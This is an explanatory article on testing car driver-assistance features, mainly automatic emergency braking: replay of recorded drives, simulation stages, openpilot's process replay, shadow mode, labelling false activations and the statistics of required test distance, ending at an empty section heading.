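# Testing driver-assistance systems by road replay and simulation: current practice and its limits

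## Driver-assistance features and the ways they are tested

A driver-assistance system is a car feature that warns, brakes, accelerates or steers while a human driver stays responsible for the driving. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not responded. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Twenty manufacturers now put automatic emergency braking on nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the American insurers' road-safety institute.

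Manufacturers test these features by playing recorded drives back through the software, running the software in simulated traffic, staging encounters on closed tracks and driving prototypes on public roads. These methods differ in cost and danger, and most of all in how much of the car and its surroundings is real.

Driver-assistance features are usually sorted on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, set out in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no driving automation. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both at once, so adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1 but becomes Level 2 when lane centring runs with it. Systems at Level 3 and above do the whole driving task and are called automated driving systems. A Level 3 system works under stated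 conditions with a person ready to take over, a Level 4 system needs no such person within its conditions, and a Level 5 system has no limiting conditions. Much of the research on testing concerns these automated driving systems rather than driver assistance. ISO and SAE began revising their joint version of the scale in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

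SAE leaves emergency braking out of its levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not perform a sustained part of the driving task. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places it at Level 0, next to lane-departure warning, and treats Levels 0 to 2 together as driver assistance. The levels also describe the role a person is supposed to have, whatever that person actually does, so someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

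Each feature uses the same processing chain. Cameras and radar, and in some cars lidar (which measures distance with laser light), collect raw signals. Perception software turns the signals into lane lines and a list of objects with positions and speeds, while localization software estimates where the car itself is. Planning software predicts where other road users will go and picks a course. Control software converts the course into commands and sends them over the CAN bus, the car's internal data network, to the electronic control units that operate the brakes and steering. Tang and colleagues describe this chain for driving automation in general. For emergency braking, planning is limited to whether, when and how hard to brake. Some systems, called end-to-end, replace perception, planning and control with a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to commands.

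### Missed and false activation

An emergency-braking function can fail through a missed activation, where it does not intervene when needed, or a false activation, where it intervenes unnecessarily, for example with a hard stop. Tuning alone cannot eliminate both errors because the same threshold governs them.

That threshold usually applies to time-to-collision, which is the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes the standard logic. The software computes time-to-collision from radar data, assuming constant speed or constant acceleration. When time-to-collision falls below the threshold, the car warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver does nothing. Two seconds is a typical threshold.

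No single time-to-collision threshold is right for every speed and road surface. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can decelerate at a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so full braking has to begin when time-to-collision is at least v/2a. On dry tarmac, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², this is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 100 km/h. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², both times double, so a two-second threshold is too late at 100 km/h. Some designs therefore raise the threshold as friction falls.

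Because drivers can also steer around an obstacle, false activations occur even when the sensors are perfect. Moving two metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 100 km/h, a swerve can therefore still prevent a crash between 1.74 and 0.9 seconds before impact, when braking no longer can. A function that brakes at 1.74 seconds will also brake for drivers who were about to overtake, but if it waits until 0.9 seconds, the car will hit the obstacle at roughly 70 km/h. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists four causes of late braking: waiting for the last steering opportunity, late detection, a time-to-collision limit that opens the braking window too late, and a sharp change of heading by either vehicle.

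Studies that vary the threshold show the same trade-off. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes work by Haus, Sherony and Gabler in which emergency braking avoided more pedestrian collisions as the threshold rose and the system's delay fell. The review adds that too high a threshold makes the system hypersensitive. Warnings must come even earlier, because the driver has to hear them and react. In *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), a study of a collision-warning system, an alert only three seconds before impact did not leave the driver time to stop, and reliable detection came with many false alarms.

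The right balance between false and missed activations depends on how much harm a false activation can do. An unexpected emergency stop frightens the driver and risks a collision from behind. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), carmakers therefore tuned emergency braking for an extremely small rate of false activations, accepted more missed ones in return, and kept the function to low speeds. Limiting it to low speeds is becoming harder, because the US rule for new cars covers braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph. In November 2026, the government proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

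Measuring both missed and false braking requires trials in which the car should brake and trials in which it should not. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a braking function in simulation. In trials where a vehicle ahead braked, the function missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. All 75 were low-speed approaches to a stopped vehicle in which the risk measures stayed below their thresholds until contact. The same campaign had only 18 trials in which the car should not have braked. It braked in four of them (22%), but 18 trials are too few to give a reliable rate. A second campaign, with vehicles crossing the car's path, had many trials of both kinds. The function braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing 24%, and braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings, or 1.1%.

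The designers chose that balance deliberately. Their function is a last-resort brake for an automated driving system, whose main driving software should already have dealt with any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several sensor scans. In a driver-assistance system, a human driver takes the place of that software, so the same miss rate would carry a different risk. The 1.1% is a rate per simulated crossing, so converting it to false stops per thousand kilometres would require knowing how often a car meets such crossings.

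### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the software's outputs are logged but do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control a real or simulated car, so they change the inputs that follow. For example, when a car approaches a stationary van in an open-loop test, the log may show that the function commanded full braking 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the van, but the camera images continue as if the car had not braked. In a closed-loop test, the car slows and the van grows more slowly in the images, until the car either stops in time or hits the van.

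An open-loop test can show whether and when a function would have triggered, but not whether the braking would have been enough. This limitation matters more for lane centring and adaptive cruise control, because these features act all the time. A small steering error shifts the car, the shift changes the next camera image, and the next command either corrects the error or adds to it. Only a closed-loop test reproduces this sequence, and it requires either a real car or a simulation accurate enough to replace one.

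### What is real in each kind of test

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, divides any test set-up into six components: the scenario (here the road and its conditions), the other road users, perception, localization, actuation (brakes, steering and the car's physical motion) and the control computer with its software. Engineers name several of the test stages after what they connect to the simulator. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and the world are computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual software in a simulated world, hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical hardware such as the control unit, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses a whole car in a partly or fully virtual environment. The table shows the typical arrangement.

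| Route | Scenario | Road users | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated (a model of the logic) |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real software on an ordinary computer |
| Replay, open loop | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded sensor data | Recorded | None: commands move nothing | Real software, sometimes on the real unit |
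| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated, sometimes a real sensor | Simulated | Mostly simulated, sometimes a real steering or brake unit | Real |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed | Virtual | Simulated or mixed | Usually real | Real | Real |
| Test track | Real, staged | Real vehicles or dummies on a script | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

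Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the in-the-loop labels in the middle rows do not specify which components are simulated. Two platforms in their sample have the same label but simulate different things. AD-VILS uses a real car with real actuation, localization and control computer, but simulates the traffic and perception. Sim-on-Wheels also uses a real car, but keeps the real sensors running and adds virtual road users. A camera that fails in low sun could disrupt a run on Sim-on-Wheels but would go unnoticed on AD-VILS. A claim that a function "passed vehicle-in-the-loop testing" is therefore hard to interpret without the six entries.

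### One emergency-braking function through the stages

A driver-assistance function that should stop a car travelling at 50 km/h on dry tarmac before it reaches a stationary van has to start braking when the van is at least 12 metres, or 0.87 seconds at that speed, away.

Model-in-the-loop testing comes first because it is cheap. The function is still a block of logic that receives the van's exact position, and engineers can run it through many thousands of combinations of speed, gap and road friction. This shows, for example, that a one-second threshold works on dry tarmac but fails where the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, like the 75 slow approaches that the thresholds missed in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

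Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the model with the actual program, so it can reveal mistakes in the code, such as a function that fails to re-arm after an earlier warning. If the simulator also renders camera images, the test can include the perception software, and the van's position becomes an estimate that may be late or wrong.

In replay testing, engineers run the function on real sensor data recorded during ordinary driving in which nobody crashed. Each brake command it issues is a possible false activation, triggered for example by a metal bridge that the radar misidentified as a van or by a parked car on the outside of a bend. Replay is well suited to finding false activations because ordinary driving supplies many harmless situations, but it is poorly suited to finding missed activations because few recordings show a vehicle staying on a collision course until impact.

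Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the control unit, which introduces delays. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* cites measurements at 120 km/h of 170 milliseconds to sense that braking is necessary and 200 milliseconds to brake. If the same delays held at 50 km/h, the latest moment at which the function could usefully act would move from 0.87 to 1.24 seconds before the car reaches the van, and a one-second threshold that passed every earlier dry-road test would fail. Neural networks may also behave differently at this stage than they did on the developers' machines, because engineers compress them to fit the car's computer.

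In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car on empty tarmac brakes for a van simulated in the car's data. The stopping distance depends on real tyres, brake pressure and weight transfer, and a failed run causes no damage.

On a test track, real sensors have to detect physical objects. Some developers interviewed for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) said that preparing track scenarios takes two weeks to a month. Track tests therefore give strong evidence about only a few situations, so the choice of situations matters a great deal. The American motoring association AAA tested four cars of the 2026 model year at intersections. According to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026), emergency braking prevented the collisions in the standardized scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle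 turned into their path.

Testing on public roads is realistic, but testers cannot control what happens, so it is a poor way to find missed activations. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show by road driving alone that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence. Road trials are better at exposing false activations and unexpected problems. One developer told Lou and colleagues that his team found lane lines hard to distinguish at sunset on Californian highways, a problem for lane centring that their staged scenarios had not led them to expect. Some false activations may still reach customers. Eleven drivers in France filed a legal complaint over cars that they say braked suddenly without warning, according to Topalidou (2026), *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom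 braking’*. The French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

### How companies combine the routes

To learn how the industry worked around the start of the decade, Lou and colleagues interviewed ten developers from ten companies and then surveyed 100 people who worked on automated driving. Simulation was already the most common method, used by 87% of respondents, while 57% tested in the real world and 52% ran unit tests. The unit tests often replayed recordings, which developers cut into short labelled clips to check the perception models. Developers also used replay for regression testing, which checks that a new version has not broken what worked before, and 55% of respondents endorsed simulators for that purpose. Only 8% had driven more than 100,000 kilometres in road tests.

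A December 2025 survey with the same number of respondents found the same unease about simulation in more detail. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 107 questions about systems at Levels 3 to 5. Among industry practitioners, 53% concentrated on real-world testing, while 62% of academic researchers used simulation platforms. In the follow-up answers, about half the responses complained that simulation may fail to capture real conditions, and 29.73% of those named "the lack of dynamic simulation". Liao and colleagues interpreted this as a worry that existing simulators do not fully support closed-loop tests. One respondent said that an open-loop test, having no feedback, gives little idea of how a perception error affects the rest of the system.

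The worry is reasonable, but it rests on few answers. The percentages in this part of the survey are consistent with 73 answers, of which 37 were about simulation and 11 of those about dynamic simulation. The follow-up phase had 27 participants, so some presumably answered more than once. The sample also leans towards research. Of the 100 respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, compared with 54% in the survey by Lou and colleagues. The team found respondents through personal contacts and through 5,200 emails to addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub, which brought 206 replies. Neither survey can show how common a practice is among the companies that sell emergency braking.

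The most recent account, *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026), covers fewer people in more depth. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners for about an hour each, one from each of nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. They found seven of the nine through their own contacts and relied on the interviewees' descriptions, without observing any testing or inspecting test records. They do not present the results as representative of the industry. The study was again about automated driving, but what the interviewees said about the in-the-loop stages probably applies to driver assistance too, since five of the companies are vehicle manufacturers and the stages work alike whoever is driving. Their remarks on when a system is ready for release apply less well, because a supervised feature also relies on a driver.

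Eight of the nine described a progression from models through software and hardware to whole vehicles, but none of them followed a fixed sequence. The plan depends on the function being tested, since parking and motorway driving call for different scenarios, environments and pass criteria. A researcher at a Swedish manufacturer checks whether each environment can provide the evidence a requirement needs. He uses software simulation to test functional behaviour, but not hardware failures or delays. He and an engineering manager in Belgium both want to move tests into simulation where they can, because physical tests are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Teams also return to earlier stages as the software and scenarios change.

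Song and colleagues sort the interviewees' difficulties into 13 challenges in four groups. Three of the challenges concern scenarios: coverage is incomplete, generated scenarios can be unrealistic, and existing databases miss much of the variety of real traffic. Practitioners respond by adding scenarios from road data and AI tools, but no interviewee reported an established way to tell when the collection is good enough.

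Another three problems concern fidelity. Simulated materials, reflections and sensor effects differ from real ones, which makes perception especially hard to test, and software can behave differently in the car than on the developers' computers. The interviewees thought a simulator's value depended on what it was used to test. One that is adequate for testing planning and control may be useless for testing perception. For the emergency-braking function, a simulator can therefore predict stopping distance reliably but be useless for testing whether the camera detects the van.

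The four challenges of test execution are more mundane and get less attention in research: systems that crash during a test, failures that engineers cannot reproduce, vehicle logs that are hard to retrieve (sometimes because data is not allowed to cross a border), and shortages of time and equipment. A tester at a Chinese manufacturer described critical failures that appear only occasionally and do not recur under identical conditions. This is a serious obstacle to investigating a false activation, since engineers may have only a single event and an incomplete log. None of the interviewees had an effective general remedy.

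The last three challenges are unclear acceptance criteria, weak safety arguments for learned software, and a shortage of published company results that can be compared. In practice, teams decide when to stop testing using a mixture of coverage figures, requirements, mileage targets and engineering experience. Two interviewees said that time and resources also influence how much testing gets done. An analyst at a Swedish manufacturer uses a formal safety argument that supports each claim with named evidence, but still finds it difficult to define "safe enough" for the top-level claim.

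## Replaying recorded drives through new software

In replay testing, engineers record the signals from a car's sensors and data network on the road, feed the recording into a new version of the software and compare its outputs with the ones they expect. Every version receives the same inputs, so a difference in the outputs usually comes from the change in the code. Road tests cannot provide identical inputs because traffic and light never repeat exactly. However, replay is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's outputs do not affect the inputs it receives. Once the new software brakes or steers differently from the recorded car, the recording no longer matches what would have happened.

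### Making the recording

A car that records drives for replay carries extra equipment, which according to Song and colleagues includes cameras, GPS modules, signal-capturing devices and specialized tools for reaching the vehicle's internal signals. The *Test Specification Study Group Report* from ASAM (2022), a standards association for automotive development and testing, describes a typical drive. It lasts about an hour, mainly because raw data from cameras, lidar and radar fill the recorder, a solid-state disk of around 10 terabytes. The disk also stores speed, acceleration, steering angle and position. After the drive, software finds and tracks objects in the raw data, and engineers extract the passages and sensor streams that a particular test needs.

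These volumes limit what a company can keep. At an average of 60 km/h, 300,000 km of driving takes 5,000 hours, and at 10 terabytes an hour the raw data would fill 50 petabytes. The German research project KIsSME set out to reduce the volume with an AI method that recognizes critical situations during the drive and stores only those. Such a filter is useful for collecting near misses but not for finding false activations, because it would discard the harmless scenes in which they happen.

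The recording also has to preserve when each event happened. In many driving systems, programs called modules exchange messages over named channels. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings from Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. An Apollo recording holds the messages from every channel, each with its creation time. The channels run at different rates, with localization logging a message every 0.1 seconds and prediction every 0.15 seconds.

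To compare scenes, Deng and colleagues needed frames in which every channel had an entry. They used the channel with the most messages as a clock, moved messages on the other channels back to the preceding tick, and repeated a channel's last message wherever it had nothing new. This is good enough for sorting scenes but would spoil a test of timing, because a message can shift by almost a full tick, and a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in 0.1 seconds.

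One program shortens recordings that contain, for example, ten minutes in the same motorway lane. It cuts a recording into segments according to the kind of scene, trims long segments and drops repeated ones. This removed more than 34% of the recorded time, and the remainder still exposed 99% of the faults that the full recordings had exposed. The researchers had planted those faults, and the recordings came from a simulator. The result is good evidence that a shorter recording can catch broken code, but weaker evidence that it can catch rare false activations. A program that describes scenes by their vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights may treat a stretch of motorway with a metal bridge as a duplicate of one without.

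### Software replay and hardware replay

ASAM's *Hardware Reprocessing / Data Replay*, a chapter of the same report, describes the work in steps. An engineer first defines the success criteria, such as the percentage of objects the perception software must detect, and the conditions under which the function has to work. A test designer then selects recordings made under those conditions, groups them into test cases and chooses the software version. The recordings serve as the scenarios, so nobody has to write them. The tests run automatically, in parallel where possible, and produce a report with the logs attached.

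In software data replay, the program under test runs on ordinary computers. A company can run many copies at once, so ASAM prefers this form early in development. In hardware data replay, the program runs on the chip that the car will use, and the test station sends the recorded data to the chip's inputs. ASAM prefers hardware replay later in development, to check functions and test robustness in varied traffic.

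Hardware replay has to run in real time, so it can reveal timing faults. If a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds but the control unit needs 60 milliseconds to process each one and drops none, the unit will be 1.7 seconds behind the road after ten seconds of driving. The emergency brake in the earlier example had to act 0.87 seconds before impact, so this delay would make it useless. A software replay that waits for each result before supplying the next image would return correct answers throughout and hide the fault.

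Both forms also let engineers corrupt the data on purpose. In a cruise-control example elsewhere in its report, ASAM considers a failed distance sensor, which would probably send either 0 or "not a number". The car must not respond with a hard stop. ASAM runs that example in a model, but engineers can overwrite the distance values in a recording in the same way and keep the rest of the real drive.

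Replay equipment has to reproduce the car's wiring as well as its data. Cameras must stay synchronized with one another and with the bus messages. Suppliers sell systems for this, including one described in S&P Global's *Vector Informatik and Solectrix unveil integrated camera data replay solution* that synchronizes real and virtual camera data. Because a fault in such equipment can look like a fault in the car, *Validating perception and sensor fusion using reliable hardware-based data reprocessing* (2025), a talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo, included methods for validating the replay system itself.

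According to the same talk, a more lasting problem is that engineers have to adapt recordings substantially whenever the software, the hardware or the car's internal network changes. Some changes affect only the format. Modern cars, for example, protect messages with running counters and checksums, so a control unit may reject a recorded message as stale until the replay station recalculates them. Other changes cannot be corrected for. If a manufacturer mounts the camera higher or fits a radar with a longer range, the old recording does not contain what the new sensor would have detected. Engineers can still use the recorded list of objects to test planning, but they can no longer use the recording to test the perception that customers will get.

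### How openpilot checks a code change

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company comma. It runs on a device that owners connect to their own cars, and it provides adaptive cruise control, lane centring and warnings, according to *openpilot Documentation*. The project's README, *openpilot*, puts the number of supported cars at more than 300 and describes the software as alpha quality, for research purposes. Commercial manufacturers probably test more elaborately, but they rarely publish how, whereas openpilot's code and many of its test results are public.

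By default, openpilot logs the road-facing cameras, the car's CAN bus, GPS, motion and temperature sensors, and software crashes, and uploads driving data to comma. The driver-facing camera and the microphone record only if the user agrees. Ordinary use therefore produces many recordings of the road but fewer of the driver.

The central replay test is process replay. openpilot consists of separate programs, or processes. An older documentation page, *Process replay*, lists processes for radar, planning, control, localization and driver monitoring, among others. The test feeds the messages from a segment, a clip of a recorded drive, to each process individually and compares the outputs with those of a stored run that the developers accepted as good. One segment represents each make of car. If the outputs differ, the developer checks whether the change was intentional and, if so, makes the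 new outputs the reference for later tests. The developer can also exclude fields from the comparison, which helps with values that vary harmlessly between runs.

That page describes an old version, and its list of processes is out of date, but the test is still in use. In April 2026, an outside contributor proposed a program that signs openpilot's logs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed after an accident (tomjwxf, 2026, *tools*). An automatic check replayed driving segments through the modified code and compared its behaviour with that of the main development version. The result was 66 passes, with no changes or errors, as expected because the proposal altered no existing files. This example shows how the check works in practice, but not how many faults it catches.

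Process replay is very sensitive to unintended changes. If a cleanup of the radar code shifts the calculated distance to the car ahead by a few centimetres, the comparison shows it before any car runs the code. But because each process receives recorded inputs, a small error in one process does not reach the next, and two changes that are harmless alone but harmful together can both pass. Using one segment for each make also leaves many models, roads and weather conditions untested.

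The reference run also limits the test, because it records what the old software did, whether or not that was right. Deng and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that the old version detected as red and the new one detects as green, which points to a possible fault in the new version. If the old version was wrong, however, the test flags the correct new answer as suspicious and passes a new version that repeats the mistake. A developer who approves many intended changes at once can also add a new fault to the reference. To settle such cases, someone has to produce an independent record of what was on the road.

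openpilot has a second tool for investigating particular drives. As *Replay driving data* explains, it publishes all the messages from a logged drive again, so the rest of the software can run as if it were on the road. A developer can block selected channels and run a new version of a process in their place. With an interface box that has six ports, developers can also send the recorded CAN messages to physical comma devices.

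Such replays are close to the original drive but not identical. When comma first published these tools, its logger was not guaranteed to store events in the order they happened. If a radar reading and a camera result arrive almost together, a replay may therefore deliver them in reverse order, and a braking function that runs 20 times a second may trigger one cycle earlier or later. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in one cycle. A strict comparison would report this as a change even if the code were the same, so developers have to tolerate small differences or force a fixed order. A fixed order makes results repeatable, but it hides faults that occur only when messages arrive in an unusual sequence.

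Comma keeps ten devices in what the README calls a testing closet, where they continuously replay routes with the latest version of its software. Running for days on real hardware can reveal crashes, overheating or memory that slowly fills up, problems that would not appear in a short clip on a developer's computer.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new software runs in a moving car and receives live sensor data, but its commands do not reach the brakes or steering. The car's existing system or its driver stays in control, and the computer logs what the new software would have done. Developers compare these hypothetical decisions with the human driver's, according to *shadow mode as the next step towards driverless cars*, an article by the law firm Linklaters. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customer cars ran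 features in the background and gave it billions of miles of driving data.

In shadow mode, the software always receives data from the current sensors through the current hardware, so it avoids replay's problem of outdated recordings, and it is tested on new kilometres. But unless the car stored the raw data, nobody can run the same drive again with a corrected version, which is the main strength of replay. Customer cars have too little storage and too slow a connection to keep everything, so they typically save short clips around selected events. If the new software's own triggers determine what is saved, the log will include false activations but not missed ones.

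*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used shadow mode to test a neural network. The network was trained to decide when to brake from the recent positions and movements of the car and the road users around it. For its first 10 million kilometres, it ran in customer and test cars without controlling the brakes. People reviewed every trigger, and emergency-braking experts checked them again. Valid triggers outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1. Li Auto then let the network brake, and the fleet drove more than a billion kilometres over six months.

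The ratio is impressive, but it cannot be converted into a rate of false braking because Wang and colleagues do not give the number of triggers. If there were 1,000 valid triggers, up to nine could have been false, or about one per 1.1 million kilometres. If there were 10,000, up to 99 could have been false, or one per 100,000 kilometres. The ratio also does not measure missed activations. Li Auto's later result covers these indirectly, showing that cars with the network drove 35% further between accidents than a baseline with conventional braking rules. The accident counts came from users' reports and impact sensors, but the company published only the relative improvement, not the counts.

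### Deciding whether a braking was false

Anyone who replays recordings to look for false activations has to judge each trigger, as Li Auto's reviewers did. This is difficult because the recorded driver usually reacted too. If the software would have braked and the driver braked half a second later, nobody knows whether there would have been a collision if the driver hadn't braked.

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, measured how much people disagree when judging automatic emergency-braking events. They wrote a simple function that brakes partially when time-to-collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds. They ran it open loop on traffic filmed by drones, treating each car in turn as the one equipped with the function. It triggered 358 times.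 In 108 of these events, a road user left the filmed area before the predicted collision, so people could judge only the remaining 250.

| Type of road | Distance driven by cars | Partial braking | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 0 | 14 |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 59 | 7 |
| Intersections | 602 km | 150 | 19 |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 | 0 |

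Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched the events and rated on a five-point scale whether the braking was justified. All three gave the same rating in 73% of the 204 events that remained after the researchers removed 46 with possible data errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. Researchers usually regard values above 0.80 as strong. The labellers saw only outlines moving on a map, and they might have agreed more if they had seen the view from the driver's seat.

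Better video would not remove every disagreement, because people mean different things by a "necessary" intervention. A driver may consider an intervention necessary if they would have welcomed it, a safety engineer if the situation was dangerous by some measure, and an accident researcher only if a crash would otherwise have followed. Labellers who do not know which object caused the braking may also approve a response to an object that did not exist, because something else in the scene looked dangerous.

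Betschinske and Peters tried a fixed rule instead of labellers' opinions. The rule keeps the car on its recorded path but assumes that its acceleration stays constant from the moment of the prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing. If the car would then have touched the other road user, who also stays on their recorded path, the rule counts the braking as justified. It classed 36 of the 204 events as justified and 168 as false. On average, the labellers' ratings were closer to the rule's than to one another's.

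Under the rule, however, the system gets credit for preventing some crashes that a driver would have prevented by easing off the accelerator. In 18 of the 36 justified cases, at least one labeller did not agree and a tiny change in speed, with far less than 1 m/s² of extra braking, would have avoided the collision. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to check human labellers, not to replace them.

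Labelling costs also grow with the amount of data. Li Auto labelled 10,000 events for training, which gave about a million short samples. A first network trained on these labels got about 70,000 of the samples wrong. Wang and colleagues treated those samples as too ambiguous to guide the training, and they attribute part of the ambiguity to annotators' different tolerances for risk.

### How many kilometres are enough

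Once people have decided which activations were false, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of kilometres replayed. If false brakings occur independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). If no false brakings are seen, the 95% upper confidence limit on r is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = 2.996/n, which engineers round to 3/n.

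A manufacturer that sees no false braking in 300,000 km can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than one per 100,000 km. If it sells 100,000 cars and each drives 15,000 km a year, the fleet covers 1.5 billion km a year, and the upper bound is 15,000 false brakings a year. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. To bring the bound down to 150 a year, the manufacturer would need 30 million km without a false braking. If a single false braking occurs during the original 300,000 km, the bound rises to one per 63,000 km.

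ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from broken parts, contains a similar calculation for emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example, which requires that false braking occur no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and may add a safety factor. If there were one such collision per 500,000 km and the safety factor were two, the target would be one false braking per million kilometres, and the function would need to drive 3 million km without any.

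This benchmark is strict because most unintended stops do not end in a collision, but lenient because it assumes emergency braking could prevent every rear-end collision. Over 10 million km, as in Li Auto's shadow phase, a manufacturer could record up to four false triggers and still meet the same target. Large fleets can supply evidence that a handful of test cars cannot, provided the company reports the number of false triggers and not only a ratio.

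The formula also assumes that every kilometre is alike, but in the drone data the simple braking function triggered about once every 3.6 km at intersections and never in almost 36,000 km of motorway. By the 3/n rule, the motorway result supports an upper bound of one activation per 12,000 km on similar motorways, but this bound does not apply to towns. Events are also not always independent. A bridge that causes a radar error will do so each time a commuter passes under it, so 100,000 km on varied roads provide more evidence than 100,000 km on the same route.

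Replay lets a company test every new software version on 300,000 recorded kilometres at little extra cost. But if engineers find five false activations in the recordings and change the threshold until all five disappear, they have fitted the software to those roads, and a count of zero on the same recordings does not support the 3/n bound. They need recordings that nobody used for tuning, and they need to replace these once the results have influenced a decision. Li Auto kept its evaluation scenes out of the training data for this reason. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing the test distance required and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

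Driving far enough to compare death rates is impractical. The hundreds of millions of kilometres mentioned earlier are the low end, and Linklaters reports estimates of up to hundreds of billions of miles. The low end follows from the 3/n rule. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a test fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

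Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the new system were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 5.4 billion miles before the expected number of deaths, 43, was far enough below the 54 expected with human drivers to rule out chance at the 95% level. That would take the same hundred cars nearly 250 years, and even then about half of such trials would fail to show the improvement. These estimates are for automated cars. With a driver-assistance system, the human driver also prevents some crashes, which makes the system's own contribution even harder to isolate.

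Recorded drives cannot fill this gap, because so few of them contain a collision course. To test whether its network would brake when it should, Li Auto had to collect 2,000 accident scenes by hand. It added 6,000 harmless scenes that might provoke unnecessary braking. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, so the full set contains about 33 hours of driving. Such a set compares software versions on difficult cases much more efficiently than ordinary driving could. But because people chose the scenes, their proportions do not match those on the road, and the results cannot be converted into a rate per kilometre.

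## How well replay scores predict driving

Divergence is the growing difference between the recorded drive and the drive that would have happened under the software being tested. Suppose the recorded car travelled at a steady 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the new software brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. In the first second the car would slow to 22 m/s and cover 23.5 metres instead of 25, leaving it 1.5 metres behind its recorded position. It would then fall another 3 metres behind every second, so two seconds after braking began it would be 4.5 metres behind.

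If the software asks for 22 m/s but the recorded car continues at 25 m/s, the recorded images no longer show what the car's camera would see. A van that appears 30 metres ahead at one point in the recording should be 34.5 metres ahead and look 13% smaller. The software also still reads a speed of 25 m/s, as if the brakes had failed. Other drivers don't react to the car's changed behaviour either. NVIDIA, which publishes driving models, gives the example of a car that changes lanes in a replay while the vehicle beside it continues along its recorded path.

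Some simulators built from recordings redraw the recorded images from the position the car would have reached, but the images get worse as that position moves further from the recorded one. For this reason, Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma typically kept the shift below 4 metres in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). They found the limit most restrictive for motion along the road. If the simulated car brakes moderately for one second and the recorded car did not, the gap between them passes 4 metres in less than two seconds.

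### Which features replay can test

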